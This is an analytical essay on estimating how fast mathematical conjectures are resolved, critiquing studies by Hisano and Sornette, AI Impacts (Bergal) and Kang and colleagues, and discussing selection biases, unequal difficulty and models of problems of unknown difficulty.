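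This growth makes the average time to proof in any list of solved problems too short. A conjecture can have taken 150 years to prove only if somebody stated it at least 150 years ago, when people stated far fewer conjectures. If the number of new conjectures grows at a rate g, and each open conjecture has a constant hazard rate h (its chance of being proved per year), the number of solved conjectures falls exponentially with time to proof, at a rate of g + h. With g at 2 per cent and h at 1 per cent, the solved conjectures will have taken 33 years on average, although the true average for all conjectures is 100 years.

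Hisano and Sornette used the same reasoning to derive a limit that doesn't depend on the hazard rate. Even if solving conjectures never made old ones rarer, growth alone would make the number of conjectures at long durations fall by at least 2 per cent with each additional year. The list had too many old open conjectures relative to young ones to fit this limit, and they concluded that it was missing many conjectures of intermediate age. They then removed every duration below 20 years, hoping that the older part of the list was more complete. The curves for solved and open conjectures were now close to each other and to the 2 per cent line, except at the four longest durations. Raising the threshold further made little difference.

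### An equation printed backwards

Hisano and Sornette took the agreement between the two curves as a sign that times to proof are close to exponential, relying on a result called the Palm–Khinchin relation. It connects the gaps between successive events with the time since the last event, as measured at a random moment. If λ is the average number of events a year, it reads

share of gaps longer than t = −(1/λ) × slope of the share of elapsed times longer than t

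Their equation 7 swaps the two shares. Suppose buses run exactly every ten minutes. Every gap is longer than four minutes, but the last bus left more than four minutes ago at only 60 per cent of random moments. The share of moments falls by 10 percentage points for each extra minute, and multiplying that rate by the average gap of ten minutes gives 100 per cent, the correct share of gaps. The printed equation instead uses the slope of the share of gaps, which is zero at four minutes, so it implies that the last bus never left more than four minutes ago. The paper's own derivation leads to the correct version, as does *Fertility Heterogeneity as a Mechanism for Power Law Distributions of Recurrence Times* (Saichev and Sornette, 2012), a study of the intervals between earthquakes. The error makes no difference in the constant-rate model, where both shares equal e^(−λt) and the relation holds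 in either direction.

A more serious difficulty is that the relation describes a single sequence in which each gap begins when the last one ends, whereas dozens of conjectures are open at once, and proving one does not cause anybody to state the next. A relation of the same form holds for overlapping conjectures if people state them at a steady pace, but Hisano and Sornette had just shown that the pace was increasing.

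Their conclusion can be rescued by a simpler argument. If the number of new conjectures has long grown at a steady rate g, then

conjectures solved after t years ÷ conjectures open for t years = hazard rate at age t ÷ g

where both counts cover the same narrow range of ages. Growth makes old cases rarer in both groups by the same factor, which cancels. If the curves for solved and open conjectures have the same shape, the ratio is the same at every age, and so is the hazard rate. Two curves that lie close together are therefore real evidence for the constant-rate model, at least for conjectures older than 20 years.

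### Where the 1 per cent comes from

To estimate the rate, Hisano and Sornette simulated lists of conjectures. They generated dates of statement at a rate growing by 2 per cent a year, drew a random time to proof for each conjecture, and looked for the settings that best matched both the observed curves and the ratio of solved to open conjectures, which they give as 42 to 80. The best constant rate was 0.01 a year, for an average time to proof of 100 years and a half-life of 69. (They published the work in *The Mathematical Intelligencer* in 2014 as *Challenges to the assessment of time-to-proof of mathematical conjectures*.)

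The ratio alone gives almost the same answer without any simulation. With 80 open conjectures and a hazard rate h, mathematicians settle 80h this year. If everything has been growing by 2 per cent a year, they settled about 2 per cent fewer last year, 2 per cent fewer again the year before, and so on. All the past years together add up to fifty times this year's figure, since 1 ÷ 0.02 is 50. So

solved ÷ open = h ÷ 0.02

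and 42 ÷ 80 gives a rate of 0.0105. The detailed shape of the curves contributes very little to the estimate, which rests mostly on two numbers, the ratio and the growth rate.

The ratio looks somewhat unreliable. The full list has 60 solved and 84 open conjectures, which gives a rate of 1.4 per cent. The 20-year threshold presumably removed 18 solved conjectures and four open ones, leaving 42 and 80. If the model were right, the threshold would remove the same share of each group and leave the ratio unchanged. Instead, it removed 30 per cent of the solved conjectures and only 5 per cent of the open ones, so recent open conjectures seem to be scarce on Wikipedia.

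The growth rate is less certain. Hisano and Sornette's formula for the number of conjectures stated up to a given year is e^(0.02 × (year − 1875)) + 2.3, which gives about 15 for 2000. Their list had 144 conjectures twelve years later, so something in the formula must be a misprint. Changing 0.02 to 0.04 raises the figure for 2000 to about 151, but moving 1875 back to the 1750s instead also gives a figure close to 144. The estimated hazard rate is proportional to the growth rate, so if the true growth was 4 per cent, the ratio implies a hazard rate of 2.1 per cent and a half-life of only 33 years.

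The number of conjectures may have grown faster than 2 per cent a year. Hisano and Sornette fitted a growth rate of 3.5 per cent a year to the cumulative number of solutions, and in a model with a constant hazard rate and steady growth, solutions and conjectures should grow at the same pace. If conjectures did not grow faster than 2 per cent a year, the hazard rate must have been rising.

The curves suggest the opposite. Above the threshold, both fell by about 2 per cent a year. That figure should be the sum of the growth rate and the hazard rate, so a growth rate of 2 per cent would imply a hazard rate of zero. If the sum is 2 per cent and the ratio is still 42 to 80, then growth was about 1.3 per cent a year and the hazard rate about 0.7 per cent, for a half-life of 100 years. Lipton and Regan (2019), in *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved*, a post on a blog about theoretical computer science,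 mistook the 2 per cent for the yearly chance of proof, although most of it comes from growth in the number of conjectures.

The same ratio thus supports anything from 0.7 to 2.1 per cent, depending on which indicator of growth one trusts. Hisano and Sornette themselves cautioned that the process changes too much over time, and the data are too few, to draw a meaningful conclusion. They said only that they could not reject a constant rate of 0.01.

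### Four curves that fit about equally well

Hisano and Sornette also tried three other distributions. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the time to proof follows a bell curve. An inverse Gaussian describes the time a quantity takes to reach a fixed level when it drifts upwards at random, which is a reasonable model of slowly accumulating progress on a problem. The Burr type III distribution allows some problems to stay open for an extremely long time. Exponential-like curves seemed to fit slightly better, but the differences were not significant, and they chose the exponential because it is the simplest.

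Their fitted settings imply very different things about conjectures:

| Distribution | Half-life | Average time to proof | Chance per year of resolution at age 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 69 years | 100 years | 1.0% |
| Lognormal | 67 years | 137 years | 0.9% |
| Inverse Gaussian | 60 years | 72 years | 2.2% |
| Burr type III | 15 years | infinite | 0.4% |

The Burr distribution can have a half-life of 15 years and still match the data because the threshold removed all durations below 20 years, leaving no evidence of how many conjectures are resolved quickly. Its average is infinite because of the slowest problems, however many quick ones there are. The data are also consistent with a century-old conjecture having either a 0.4 per cent or a 2.2 per cent chance of resolution each year. Reporting only the exponential fit would therefore give a false impression of precision.

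Lipton and Regan raised a related doubt about the model's lack of memory. They compared it with the Doomsday Argument, which assumes that you come across a thing at a random moment in its lifetime. There is then a 75 per cent chance that it is not in the last quarter of that lifetime, so a conjecture that has been open for t years has a 75 per cent chance of staying open for at least another t/3. For a conjecture that has been open for 87 years, this means at least 29 more years, and a constant hazard rate of 1 per cent a year gives almost exactly the same chance. But for one that has been open for 300 years, the Doomsday Argument still gives a 75 per cent chance of another century, while the constant-rate model gives 37 per cent.

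Lipton and Regan acknowledge that the constant-rate estimate uses data, whereas the Doomsday Argument uses only a problem's age. People also tend to hear of conjectures when something has happened, rather than at random moments. But the constant-rate model clearly fails for the conjectures that stay open longest. Lipton and Regan mention the honeycomb conjecture, which says that a hexagonal grid divides a surface into equal areas with the least total boundary. It was on record by 36 BCE, and Thomas Hales proved it in 1999. At a rate of 1 per cent a year, a given conjecture has about a one in 700 million chance of staying unproved that long.

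### A half-life of 117 years

AI Impacts, an organisation that studies the future of artificial intelligence, used a method that does not depend on how fast people state conjectures (Bergal 2020, *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*). Its researchers collected conjectures from Wikipedia in 2014, recorded when they were stated and resolved, and updated their status in 2020. They fitted an exponential to the Kaplan–Meier curve and found a half-life of 117 years, which corresponds to a hazard rate of about 0.6 per cent a year and an average time to proof of 169 years.

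Each step of a Kaplan–Meier curve compares only conjectures that have reached the same age, so it doesn't matter that there are many more young conjectures than old ones. This is an advantage over Hisano and Sornette's simulation, whose answer doubles if the growth rate doubles. The exponential also fitted the curve closely, which is some evidence that the hazard rate does not change much with age.

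Bergal's team used a cruder method for the last step, fitting the exponential with a spreadsheet function that draws a straight line through the logarithms of the points on the curve. The function gives a point based on two or three very old conjectures as much weight as one based on a hundred young ones, and Bergal warns that the far end of the curve contains few data points. In the five-problem example, applying the function to the three steps gives a rate of 1.1 per cent, while dividing resolutions by years at risk gives 0.9 per cent. The team also left out the final point, at 750 years, because the share of conjectures still open there was zero, which has no logarithm. This probably made little difference, since the fitted curve has only about 1 per cent of conjectures still open by then.

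The difference between 0.6 and 1 per cent is smaller than it looks, given how uncertain the higher figure is. Hisano and Sornette's list can be checked against data from Kang and colleagues, whose study of knowledge growth includes a table of 61 proved conjectures. These took 55 years to prove on average, with a median of 33. Suppose that Hisano and Sornette's solved conjectures took equally long, and that their open ones were on average equally old, as the constant-rate model with steady growth predicts. Their 144 conjectures had then been open for a total of about 7,900 years, and 60 resolutions in that time give a rate of about 0.8 per cent a year. This is only a plausibility check, because the two lists overlap but are not identical, but it suggests that 1 per cent is somewhat high for Hisano and Sornette's conjectures.

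### Testing for a change over time

A constant-rate fit shows that the hazard rate is about the same for young and old conjectures. It doesn't show that the rate was the same in 1900 as in 2000, because the fit pools proofs from different centuries. To see a change over time, one would divide the number of conjectures resolved in each period by the total years that conjectures spent open during that period. Among the researchers in these studies, only Kang and colleagues look for a trend over calendar time, and they use a different method.

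They collected conjectures that mathematicians had proved since 1960, using a Wikipedia list and expert advice, and asked whether the later proofs had taken longer. They left out open and disproved conjectures, reasoning that only a proof marks the moment when understanding becomes mastery. They averaged the durations for years with several proofs, which gave 32 yearly figures. Two measures of rank correlation showed only a weak relationship between duration and year of proof, and two tests for a steady rise or fall found no significant trend.

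Dating a proof involves some judgement. Neil Robertson and Paul Seymour proved Wagner's conjecture of 1970, about which networks can occur inside others, in a series of twenty papers published between 1983 and 2004. Kang and colleagues counted it as proved in 1983, after 13 years, but using the date of the last paper would give 34. Averaging by year also weights proofs unequally. Five proofs from 1984 count as a single observation, as do two from 1998, which average 221 years because one of them settled Kepler's conjecture of 1611 on the densest packing of spheres.

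The test could easily have missed a change. If times to proof are exponentially distributed, they scatter so widely that even a direct comparison of the earlier 30 proofs with the later 31 would fail to detect a rise of 50 per cent more often than it succeeded. And the durations in the table do rise:

| Year of proof | Proofs | Median time to proof |
|---|---|---|
| 1962–1990 | 23 | 24 years |
| 1992–2004 | 24 | 28 years |
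| 2008–2021 | 14 | 45 years |

This may be a real slowdown, though the periods are arbitrary and the last group is small. It may equally result from the time conjectures take to become well known. Eleven of the 24 proofs from 1992 to 2004 took less than 25 years, but none of those from 2008 onwards did. Mathematicians have surely settled some young conjectures since 2008 too, but a conjecture stated in 2000 and proved in 2010 has had little time to become well known enough to be on the list.

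## Checking the estimate for missing problems and unequal difficulty

The time it takes a conjecture to become well known also distorts the estimated hazard rate, and lists of famous conjectures have several other faults. Some of these faults make the fitted rates of 0.6 to 1 per cent a year too low, and others make them too high. Nobody has measured these errors directly, but simple arithmetic shows roughly how large each could be.

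### Quick solutions and late fame

Conjectures that somebody proves within a few months rarely become famous. According to Quanta Magazine's *The Subtle Art of the Mathematical Conjecture* (2019), a great conjecture must not be too easy, and if a proof comes within months, the person who made the conjecture should perhaps have thought longer before announcing it. One of Hilbert's 23 problems was too easy by this standard. His student Max Dehn settled the problem, which was about polyhedra (solids with flat faces) of equal volume, in the same year Hilbert posed it. People remember that it was once open only because Hilbert put it on his list.

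Leaving out quick solutions makes the hazard rate look too low. Suppose the true rate is 1 per cent a year, but a conjecture gets onto the list only after staying open for 20 years. The constant-rate model assumes that age makes no difference, so a listed conjecture will take another 100 years on average after it qualifies, or 120 in total. Dividing resolutions by years at risk then gives 1/120, or 0.83 per cent. If the true rate is 5 per cent, the average is 40 years and the estimate is 2.5 per cent, half the correct figure. Counting each conjecture's years at risk from when it qualifies for the list gives the right answer in both cases.

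The list that Hisano and Sornette used shows signs of this problem. If the number of new conjectures grows by 2 per cent a year and the hazard rate is 1 per cent, 45 per cent of solved conjectures should have taken less than 20 years, and 45 per cent of open ones should be less than 20 years old. The actual shares were about 30 and 5 per cent. If the older part of the list is complete, it lacks about 17 quickly solved conjectures and 60 young open ones. Adding these would raise the rough estimate of the hazard rate, based on 60 resolutions in a combined 7,900 years, from 0.8 to 0.9 per cent a year, so this fault alone has little effect on the estimate.

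Hard problems are also more likely to become famous. Of two conjectures stated in 1950 and still open, the one that several well-known mathematicians have tried and failed to resolve is more likely to have a Wikipedia page. This also lowers the estimated rate, and starting the count later doesn't correct this, because the listed conjectures are harder than the others. The estimate is correct for famous conjectures but too low for conjectures in general. Green's working list of problems that interested him had a rate of 2 per cent a year, two to three times that of the Wikipedia conjectures. This fits the explanation, though the lists differ in many other ways.

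Some conjectures become famous by accident. According to Quanta Magazine, Christian Goldbach's 1742 conjecture that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes owes its fame to a novel published in 2000. As a publicity stunt, the publisher offered a million dollars for a proof within two years. But a publisher can offer such a prize only for an open problem, so even conjectures that become famous by accident tend to be ones that have stayed unsolved for a long time.

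### Forgotten failures and remembered successes

Bergal notes that people may be more likely to remember an old conjecture if somebody solved it, which would make the estimated rate too high. Of 100 conjectures stated in 1800 with a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, about 14 would still be open in 2000. If mathematicians had forgotten half of those 14, the estimated rate would be 1.2 per cent, and if they had forgotten all of them, it would be 1.5 per cent.

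The conjecture that stayed open longest on Bergal's list, at 750 years, has been solved. We would expect this pattern if old unsolved conjectures had been forgotten, but a single case is weak evidence. A better check would be to collect conjectures from old books and journals and count how many of the unsolved ones are missing from modern lists.

Bergal also suspects that people are more likely to remember recently solved conjectures, but thinks this matters only because the number of new conjectures per year has changed. That would be true if the list contained only solved problems. When it also contains open ones, this bias raises the estimated rate even if people state conjectures at a steady pace. In the earlier example, three solutions in 350 years gave a rate of 0.9 per cent a year. If somebody reads in a newspaper that an obscure 30-year-old conjecture has been proved and adds it to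 the list, there are four solutions in 380 years, or 1.1 per cent. Obscure unsolved conjectures don't get added this way. Counting a conjecture only if it was listed before it was resolved would avoid this bias.

The later update of Bergal's list may have the opposite problem of missing some resolutions. The data appear to contain none between 2014, when the team collected the conjectures, and the update in 2020. If about 84 conjectures were open, as on Hisano and Sornette's list, a rate of 0.6 per cent a year would lead to about three resolutions in six years, and the chance of none would be about 5 per cent. At 1 per cent a year, that chance would be less than 1 per cent. The team may have overlooked some proofs, or the remaining conjectures may be unusually hard.

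Three missed resolutions would barely change a rate based on centuries of data. But these six years are the data least affected by memory, because the conjectures were listed before anyone knew whether they would be resolved. It is worrying that these years differ from the rest, and somebody should recheck the status of each conjecture.

### Uncertain dates

Hisano and Sornette could not date 16 of the conjectures. Without these, and with 2 per cent growth, the estimated hazard rate is 1.4 per cent. If all 16 were open, the full list would have 60 solved conjectures and 100 open ones, and the rate would be 1.2 per cent. If all 16 were solved, the list would have 76 solved and 84 open, and the rate would be 1.8 per cent.

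Even famous problems can have more than one plausible starting date. The P versus NP problem asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Lipton and Regan's *Predicting When P=NP is Resolved* traces it to a 1956 letter from Kurt Gödel to John von Neumann, but also mentions Stephen Cook's precise statement of 1971. By 2012, the problem had been open for either 56 or 41 years. Choosing the earlier date lowers the estimated rate because it adds years without adding resolutions. If every conjecture on Hisano and Sornette's list were ten years older than recorded, the rough estimate of 0.8 per cent would fall to 0.6 per cent.

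The date of a solution can be uncertain too. Thomas Bloom tracks the many open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős on a website. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) notes Bloom's warning that somebody may have solved a problem decades before its status on the site changed. Using status changes as dates of proof would make those old solutions look recent and could show an acceleration that never happened. METR used the publication year of the cited paper instead, but still considered the resulting series very weak evidence.

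The best way to deal with uncertain dates is to record the earliest and latest plausible ones and calculate the rate with both. This doesn't help with years in which nobody worked on a problem. The problem of squaring the circle, which means constructing a square of the same area with ruler and compass, goes back to antiquity, and mathematicians proved it impossible only in 1882. But surely people did not work on it every year. Counting the idle years makes mathematicians look slower than they were when they tried.

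### Why solved problems alone mislead

The forecast based only on solved problems was flawed, and growth in the number of conjectures makes the error much larger. According to Hisano and Sornette, one reader of *New Scientist* had defended the forecast as "certainly not flawed".

Suppose mathematicians stated 100 conjectures in 2000, the number had been growing by 2 per cent a year, and every open conjecture had a hazard rate of 1 per cent. The proofs that appeared in 2000 would then be distributed as follows:

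| Year of statement | Conjectures stated that year | Still open in 2000 | Proved in 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | 100 | 100 | 1.00 |
| 1950 | 37 | 22 | 0.22 |
| 1900 | 14 | 5 | 0.05 |
| 1850 | 5 | 1.1 | 0.01 |

The number of proofs falls by a factor of about 4.5 for every 50 years further back. Earlier solutions account for a factor of about 1.65, and the remaining factor of 2.7 arises because people had stated fewer conjectures. Someone who looked only at solved conjectures would attribute the whole decline to mathematicians solving problems quickly, and would estimate a hazard rate of 3 per cent a year instead of 1 per cent.

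Epidemiologists face the same problem when they estimate how long an infected person takes to infect somebody else. They usually start with a new patient and work backwards to the person who infected them. As *Estimation in emerging epidemics* explains, this gives too few long intervals while an epidemic is growing, because most of the people who could have passed on the disease caught it recently. *Forward-looking serial intervals correctly link epidemic growth to reproduction numbers* gives a general formula for delays of this kind. For conjectures, it becomes

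share of today's proofs that took t years ∝ conjectures stated t years ago × true chance of taking t years

where ∝ means "is proportional to". Hisano and Sornette derived the same relation.

One could correct for growth by weighting each proof by e^(0.02t), where t is the number of years the conjecture was open. A conjecture proved after ten years would get a weight of 1.2, but Fermat's Last Theorem, which took about 350 years, would get a weight of about 1,100. One or two very old conjectures would then largely determine the result.

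It is better to work forwards from when conjectures were stated. *Best practices for estimating and reporting epidemiological delay distributions of infectious diseases* describes grouping cases by when the first event happened and then following them. For mathematics, this means taking all the conjectures stated in, say, the 1920s and recording what happened to each, including those still open. Growth in later decades then can't affect the result. But if the list leaves out open conjectures that people have forgotten, the estimated times to resolution will still be too short.

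### Unequal difficulty

The calculations so far give every conjecture the same chance of being solved, which is obviously wrong. Suppose that half of a thousand new conjectures are easy, with a 5 per cent chance of a solution each year, and half are hard, with a 0.2 per cent chance. The average hazard rate starts at 2.6 per cent and then falls:

| Years since statement | Easy conjectures still open | Hard conjectures still open | Average hazard rate |
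|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 500 | 2.6% |
| 10 | 303 | 490 | 2.0% |
| 25 | 143 | 476 | 1.3% |
| 50 | 41 | 452 | 0.6% |
| 100 | 3 | 409 | 0.2% |

The average chance that an open conjecture is resolved in a given year falls by more than three quarters in 50 years because mathematicians have already solved most of the easy ones. They are as capable as before, and no conjecture has become harder. Dividing all the resolutions in the first century by the years at risk gives a hazard rate of 1.1 per cent, but no conjecture on the list ever had a yearly chance close to that. As an average, the rate is too low for new conjectures and too high for old ones.

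Mathematicians will therefore tend to solve the problems on a fixed list more slowly over time, even if their productivity is constant. This may partly explain the slowdown in the Open Problems Project. The set of all open conjectures behaves differently because people keep adding easy ones. If the number of new conjectures in the example grew by 2 per cent a year, the average hazard rate of the open conjectures would settle at about 1.3 per cent.

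Difficulty doesn't really come in two kinds, of course. Coefficient Giving's *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, a report by a philanthropic funder on when AI might match human abilities, uses a formula that allows for a continuous range:

chance of success next year = 1 ÷ (N + n/v)

Here 1/N is the chance in the first year, n is the number of years of failure so far, and v measures how confident one is about the difficulty. The formula is for a single project of unknown difficulty, but it also works for a group of conjectures if v measures how similar they are. With a first-year chance of 1 in 100, it gives:

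| v | After 50 years of failure | After 100 years of failure |
|---|---|---|
| 10 (nearly equal difficulty) | 1 in 105 | 1 in 110 |
| 1 | 1 in 150 | 1 in 200 |
| 0.1 (extremely unequal) | 1 in 600 | 1 in 1,100 |

The close fit of Bergal's Kaplan–Meier curve to an exponential does not show that the conjectures are about equally hard. Unequal difficulty would make the curve flatten with age, but even with v at 1, the flattening would be hard to detect for a long time. After 50 years, 66 per cent of conjectures would still be open, compared with 70 per cent under an exponential with the same half-life. After 150 years, the figures would be 40 and 35 per cent. With 144 conjectures, random variation alone is at least four percentage points at these ages. The difference becomes clear only after about 300 years, when the figures would be 25 and 12 per cent, and few conjectures are that old.

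The way conjectures become famous could also hide differences in difficulty. After 50 years, 92 per cent of the open conjectures in the example are hard, so a list of conjectures that became famous at that age would look fairly uniform in difficulty. Coefficient Giving correctly describes Bergal's conjectures as not explicitly selected for difficulty, but choosing famous ones probably had much the same effect.

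Unequal difficulty may also explain why the constant-rate model and the Doomsday Argument give different predictions for old conjectures. Lipton and Regan concluded from this conflict that at least one of the two must be wrong. An old conjecture is probably a hard one, so its age is evidence about its future even if its own chance of being solved never changes. With v at 1, a conjecture that has been open for 300 years has an 80 per cent chance of staying open for another century, which is close to the Doomsday Argument's 75 per cent.

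### Growing effort can hide the decline

The letter to *New Scientist* described a growing number of mathematicians with improving methods. If effort grows, each conjecture's chance of being solved should rise over time, which can exactly cancel the effect of unequal difficulty.

Suppose a group of conjectures has v at 1 and a first-year chance of 1 in 100, and the effective effort on each grows by 1 per cent a year. After a century, mathematicians have put in about 172 times the effort of the first year. The formula, with units of effort in place of years, gives a chance of 1 in 272 for the next unit. But effort has grown 2.72-fold, so the chance for the whole year is again 1 in 100, as it is in every year in between. The group therefore fits the constant-rate model exactly, even though each conjecture in it has become easier to solve every year and the hard ones make up a growing share.

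Effort may not produce solutions this smoothly. According to Quanta Magazine, the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem required mathematical tools that took more than three centuries to develop. The chance of a proof must have been close to zero for most of that time. A reader of Lipton and Regan's post suggested that the chance of solving a problem jumps when a new tool arrives and then fades. If one tool helps with many problems, their solutions will come in clusters, and the usual standard errors, which treat each solution as independent, will be too small.

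Comparing conjectures stated at different dates could show whether two effects are cancelling. In the example, conjectures stated a century later would start with a hazard rate of 2.7 per cent, as long as they were no harder than the original ones. In a true constant-rate model, they would start at the same 1 per cent as the originals.

### A checklist for a better study

- Use a list from a past date. Wikipedia keeps old versions of its pages, so its list of unsolved problems from 2015 is still available, though checking what has happened to each problem takes a lot of time. At a hazard rate of 1 per cent, 200 open conjectures would produce about 20 resolutions in ten years, enough to estimate the rate to within about a fifth.

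- Record when each conjecture entered the list, and count years at risk only from then on. Where the date of statement or solution is uncertain, record a range.

- Have experts grade the problems by difficulty before anyone knows the results, and estimate a separate rate for each grade. Otherwise a shift towards harder problems will look like a fall in ability.

- Calculate the hazard rate by calendar year as well as by age. Comparing conjectures aged 20 to 40 in the 1920s with conjectures of the same age in the 2000s would show whether the rate had changed over time. But the later group also consists of different conjectures, so a lower rate could mean either that mathematicians had become less productive or that people had begun to state harder problems.

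- Test the method on simulated data. Artificial lists like Hisano and Sornette's could show whether a method works: generate conjectures with a known rate, delete many of the quick solutions and some of the old failures, and see whether the method still recovers the rate. It should also be tried on a simulated history in which growing effort hides unequal difficulty, since a method that reports only a constant rate there would miss both changes.

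## What a constant rate says about output per mathematician

Suppose the errors in the lists roughly cancel, so the hazard rate is 1 per cent a year. Suppose also that the number of mathematicians grows by 2 per cent a year, close to the growth of world population that Hisano and Sornette used as a stand-in. Output per mathematician could then be stable or halving every 23 years, depending on how many problems are open and how much work people have already put into them.

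### If open problems multiply with the profession

In a hypothetical profession, 1,000 mathematicians work on 1,000 open problems, and the number of mathematicians grows by 2 per cent a year. Each poses three problems per century, so together they pose 30 in the first year. At a hazard rate of 1 per cent a year, they resolve 10, so the number of open problems grows by 20, which is also 2 per cent. After 35 years both numbers have doubled, and the mathematicians pose 60 problems a year and resolve 20. Each resolution still takes 100 years of one mathematician's work.

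In general, if M mathematicians pose p problems each per year and S problems are open, the stock changes by pM − hS a year, where h is the hazard rate. For the stock to grow at the same rate g as the profession, this change must equal gS. It follows that S = pM ÷ (g + h), and

resolutions ÷ problems posed = h ÷ (g + h) = 0.01 ÷ 0.03 = 1/3

Mathematicians therefore solve one problem for every three they pose. In this model somebody eventually solves every problem, but in a growing profession most problems are recent, and mathematicians have not yet had time to solve most of those.

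Hisano and Sornette assumed in their simulation that each mathematician generates the same number of conjectures per unit of time. They chose the hazard rate partly to reproduce the share of conjectures solved in their data, about one in three (42 of 122), so the simulation's match with that share is not evidence that output per mathematician is stable.

The number of famous conjectures probably hasn't kept pace with the number of mathematicians. Grossman's count of publishing authors grew by 5.3 per cent a year from the 1950s to the 1990s. If the number of conjectures grew by only 2 per cent a year over that time, conjectures per author halved about every 22 years. With a constant hazard rate, resolutions per author fell at the same rate.

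Output per mathematician could still be stable, because Wikipedia lists only famous conjectures. The number of ordinary open problems may well have grown as fast as the profession, but nobody has counted them.

### If everyone works on the same list

Now suppose that the thousand mathematicians stop posing problems and that they and all their successors work on the original thousand. After 35 years it takes twice as many people to give each open problem the same 1 per cent chance, so each person's contribution to that chance has halved. Resolutions per mathematician fall even faster, because the list is also getting shorter:

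| Years | Mathematicians | Open problems | Resolutions a year | Years of work per resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 | 100 |
| 35 | 2,000 | 707 | 7.1 | 280 |
| 69 | 4,000 | 500 | 5.0 | 800 |
| 104 | 8,000 | 354 | 3.5 | 2,260 |

The work needed for a resolution doubles every 23 years, although the half-life stays at 69 years throughout.

*Scientific stagnation*, a set of notes by the writer Gwern, describes the same mistake for science as a whole. The difficulty of problems and the resources people spend on them may both grow exponentially, so we can predict little from the claim that problems are getting harder alone. Gwern's example is world population, which grew 3.75-fold between 1900 and 2000. If the number of scientists had grown only that much and each had become half as productive, total output would still have risen by more than 80 per cent.

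The table doesn't show why output per mathematician falls. One possible cause is crowding, since eight people working on one problem may duplicate each other's work. The problems left at the end may also be harder than those solved first. Or the newcomers may be less able, which is what people often mean by declining productivity, but a constant hazard rate doesn't favor this explanation over the others.

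### If nobody knows how hard a problem is

The example with Coefficient Giving's formula showed that growing effort can hide the greater difficulty of the remaining problems. A third derivation of the constant rate builds on this. Owen Cotton-Barratt, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, worked out the main step in *How to treat problems of unknown difficulty* (2014). He assumed that each problem has a difficulty D and that people solve it once their total effort reaches D. They don't know D, even to the nearest factor of ten.

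Someone who knows nothing about the scale of D should hold beliefs that look the same whether one measures effort in hours or in centuries. Only a power law has this property. If people have spent an effort of z without success, they learn that D is greater than z, and their remaining beliefs form what statisticians call a Pareto distribution. The chance that D is more than k times z is then k^(−α), where the number α, the shape parameter, sets how quickly large difficulties become implausible. From this follows a simple rule:

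chance of success from one more unit of effort = α ÷ z

The chance per unit of effort falls in inverse proportion to the effort already spent. If the profession has grown by 2 per cent a year for a long time, 1,000 mathematicians working now have 50,000 years of work behind them, including their predecessors'. Assume that each problem gets a fixed share of this work. The share cancels, and with α at 0.5 the chance of solving a given problem this year is 0.5 × 1,000 ÷ 50,000, or 1 per cent. While effort grows exponentially, each year adds the same proportion to the total, so

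hazard rate = α × growth rate of effort = 0.5 × 0.02 = 0.01

A year of work produces half as much after 35 years, as with the fixed list, even though mathematicians have not changed. The first 1,000 years of work on a problem can show whether its difficulty is below 1,000, but the next 1,000 can rule out only the range from 1,000 to 2,000, which is one doubling out of many that seemed possible. Each doubling of total effort resolves the same share of the problems still open, 29 per cent (1 − 2^(−0.5)).

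Coefficient Giving's formula reduces to this rule once past effort is large, with v in the place of α.

The argument explains why the hazard rate might be constant but not why it should be 1 per cent. Setting α to 0.5 is just what produces that figure. Cotton-Barratt thought it hard to find α by pure reasoning and hoped to estimate it from a broad class of solved problems. Conjectures allow a rough estimate of this kind, since α is the hazard rate divided by the growth rate of effort. Bergal's hazard rate of 0.6 per cent a year and the 5.3 per cent annual growth in Grossman's count of authors give an α of about 0.11 rather than 0.5. At that value, doubling all past effort would resolve only 7 or 8 per cent of the open problems instead of 29 per cent.

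### Where the model strains

Cotton-Barratt lists Goldbach's conjecture, along with fusion reactors and machine superintelligence, as a problem whose difficulty nobody knows to within an order of magnitude. But it also shows where the Pareto rule can fail. The rule implies a real chance of success at every moment, and he points out that we may be confident we are not that close. If number theorists know that none of their methods comes near a proof, the chance of one this year is almost zero, even if the rule implies a higher one. The rule might still hold on average over many conjectures, with some far from a proof and others close to one.

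The result also depends on when effort starts to count. The calculation above counts a share of all earlier mathematics as effort on a new conjecture. That makes sense if earlier theory is useful for the proof, but it doesn't fit well with the idea that people have tried and failed. If only work after the conjecture was stated counts, total effort starts at zero and its percentage growth is very fast at first. With α at 0.5 and growth of 2 per cent a year, the hazard rate would be 5.5 per cent at age 10, 1.6 per cent at age 50 and 1.2 per cent at age 100. Of the conjectures still open at age 20, about 53 per cent would survive to age 50, compared with 74 per cent at a steady hazard rate of 1 per cent a year.

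Such a fall should show up in a Kaplan–Meier curve unless the list lacks most of the quick proofs, as Wikipedia's list probably does. Bergal's close exponential fit is therefore some, but not strong, evidence that earlier mathematics counts or that the model is wrong.

The Pareto distribution also has no upper limit. As a simpler approximation, Cotton-Barratt assumes that D is equally likely to fall in any doubling between a lowest and a highest plausible value. If y is the highest value, the chance of a solution per unit of effort is 1 ÷ (z × ln(y/z)), which again falls roughly as 1/z. With effort growing by 2 per cent a year, a hazard rate of 1 per cent requires y to be 7.4 times the effort spent so far. The hazard rate then climbs to 2 per cent after 50 years, and every problem is solved within a century. Cotton-Barratt recommends the approximation only locally, and it clearly breaks down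 when extended very far for conjectures that can stay open for centuries.

Not every problem has such a wide range of possible difficulties. Cotton-Barratt considers a task with a large predictable part, where luck doesn't help until somebody has done the routine work. The four colour theorem was partly like this, because its proof needed a long computer check. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)*, an essay on choosing which problems to work on, gives the example of clearing a heap of rubbish from a backyard, where each hour of hauling removes about as much as the last. It also notes that some problems may have no solution. The Pareto rule excludes this, since it implies that enough effort will solve any problem. If a tenth of all conjectures could never be settled either way, the share still open would level off at 10 per cent, although hardly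 any list of conjectures is old enough to show this.

### From one problem to a whole field

A single problem is either resolved or unresolved, so the returns to working on it can decline smoothly only in expectation. For actual results to show a smooth decline, there must be many problems whose difficulties differ enormously. Cotton-Barratt argues this in *Theory behind logarithmic returns*, assuming that difficulties spread smoothly over several orders of magnitude, that harder problems are not systematically more valuable, and that no single discovery is far more valuable than the rest. The last two assumptions are doubtful for mathematics, where people often prize a theorem because it was hard, but an unweighted count of resolved problems needs only the first.

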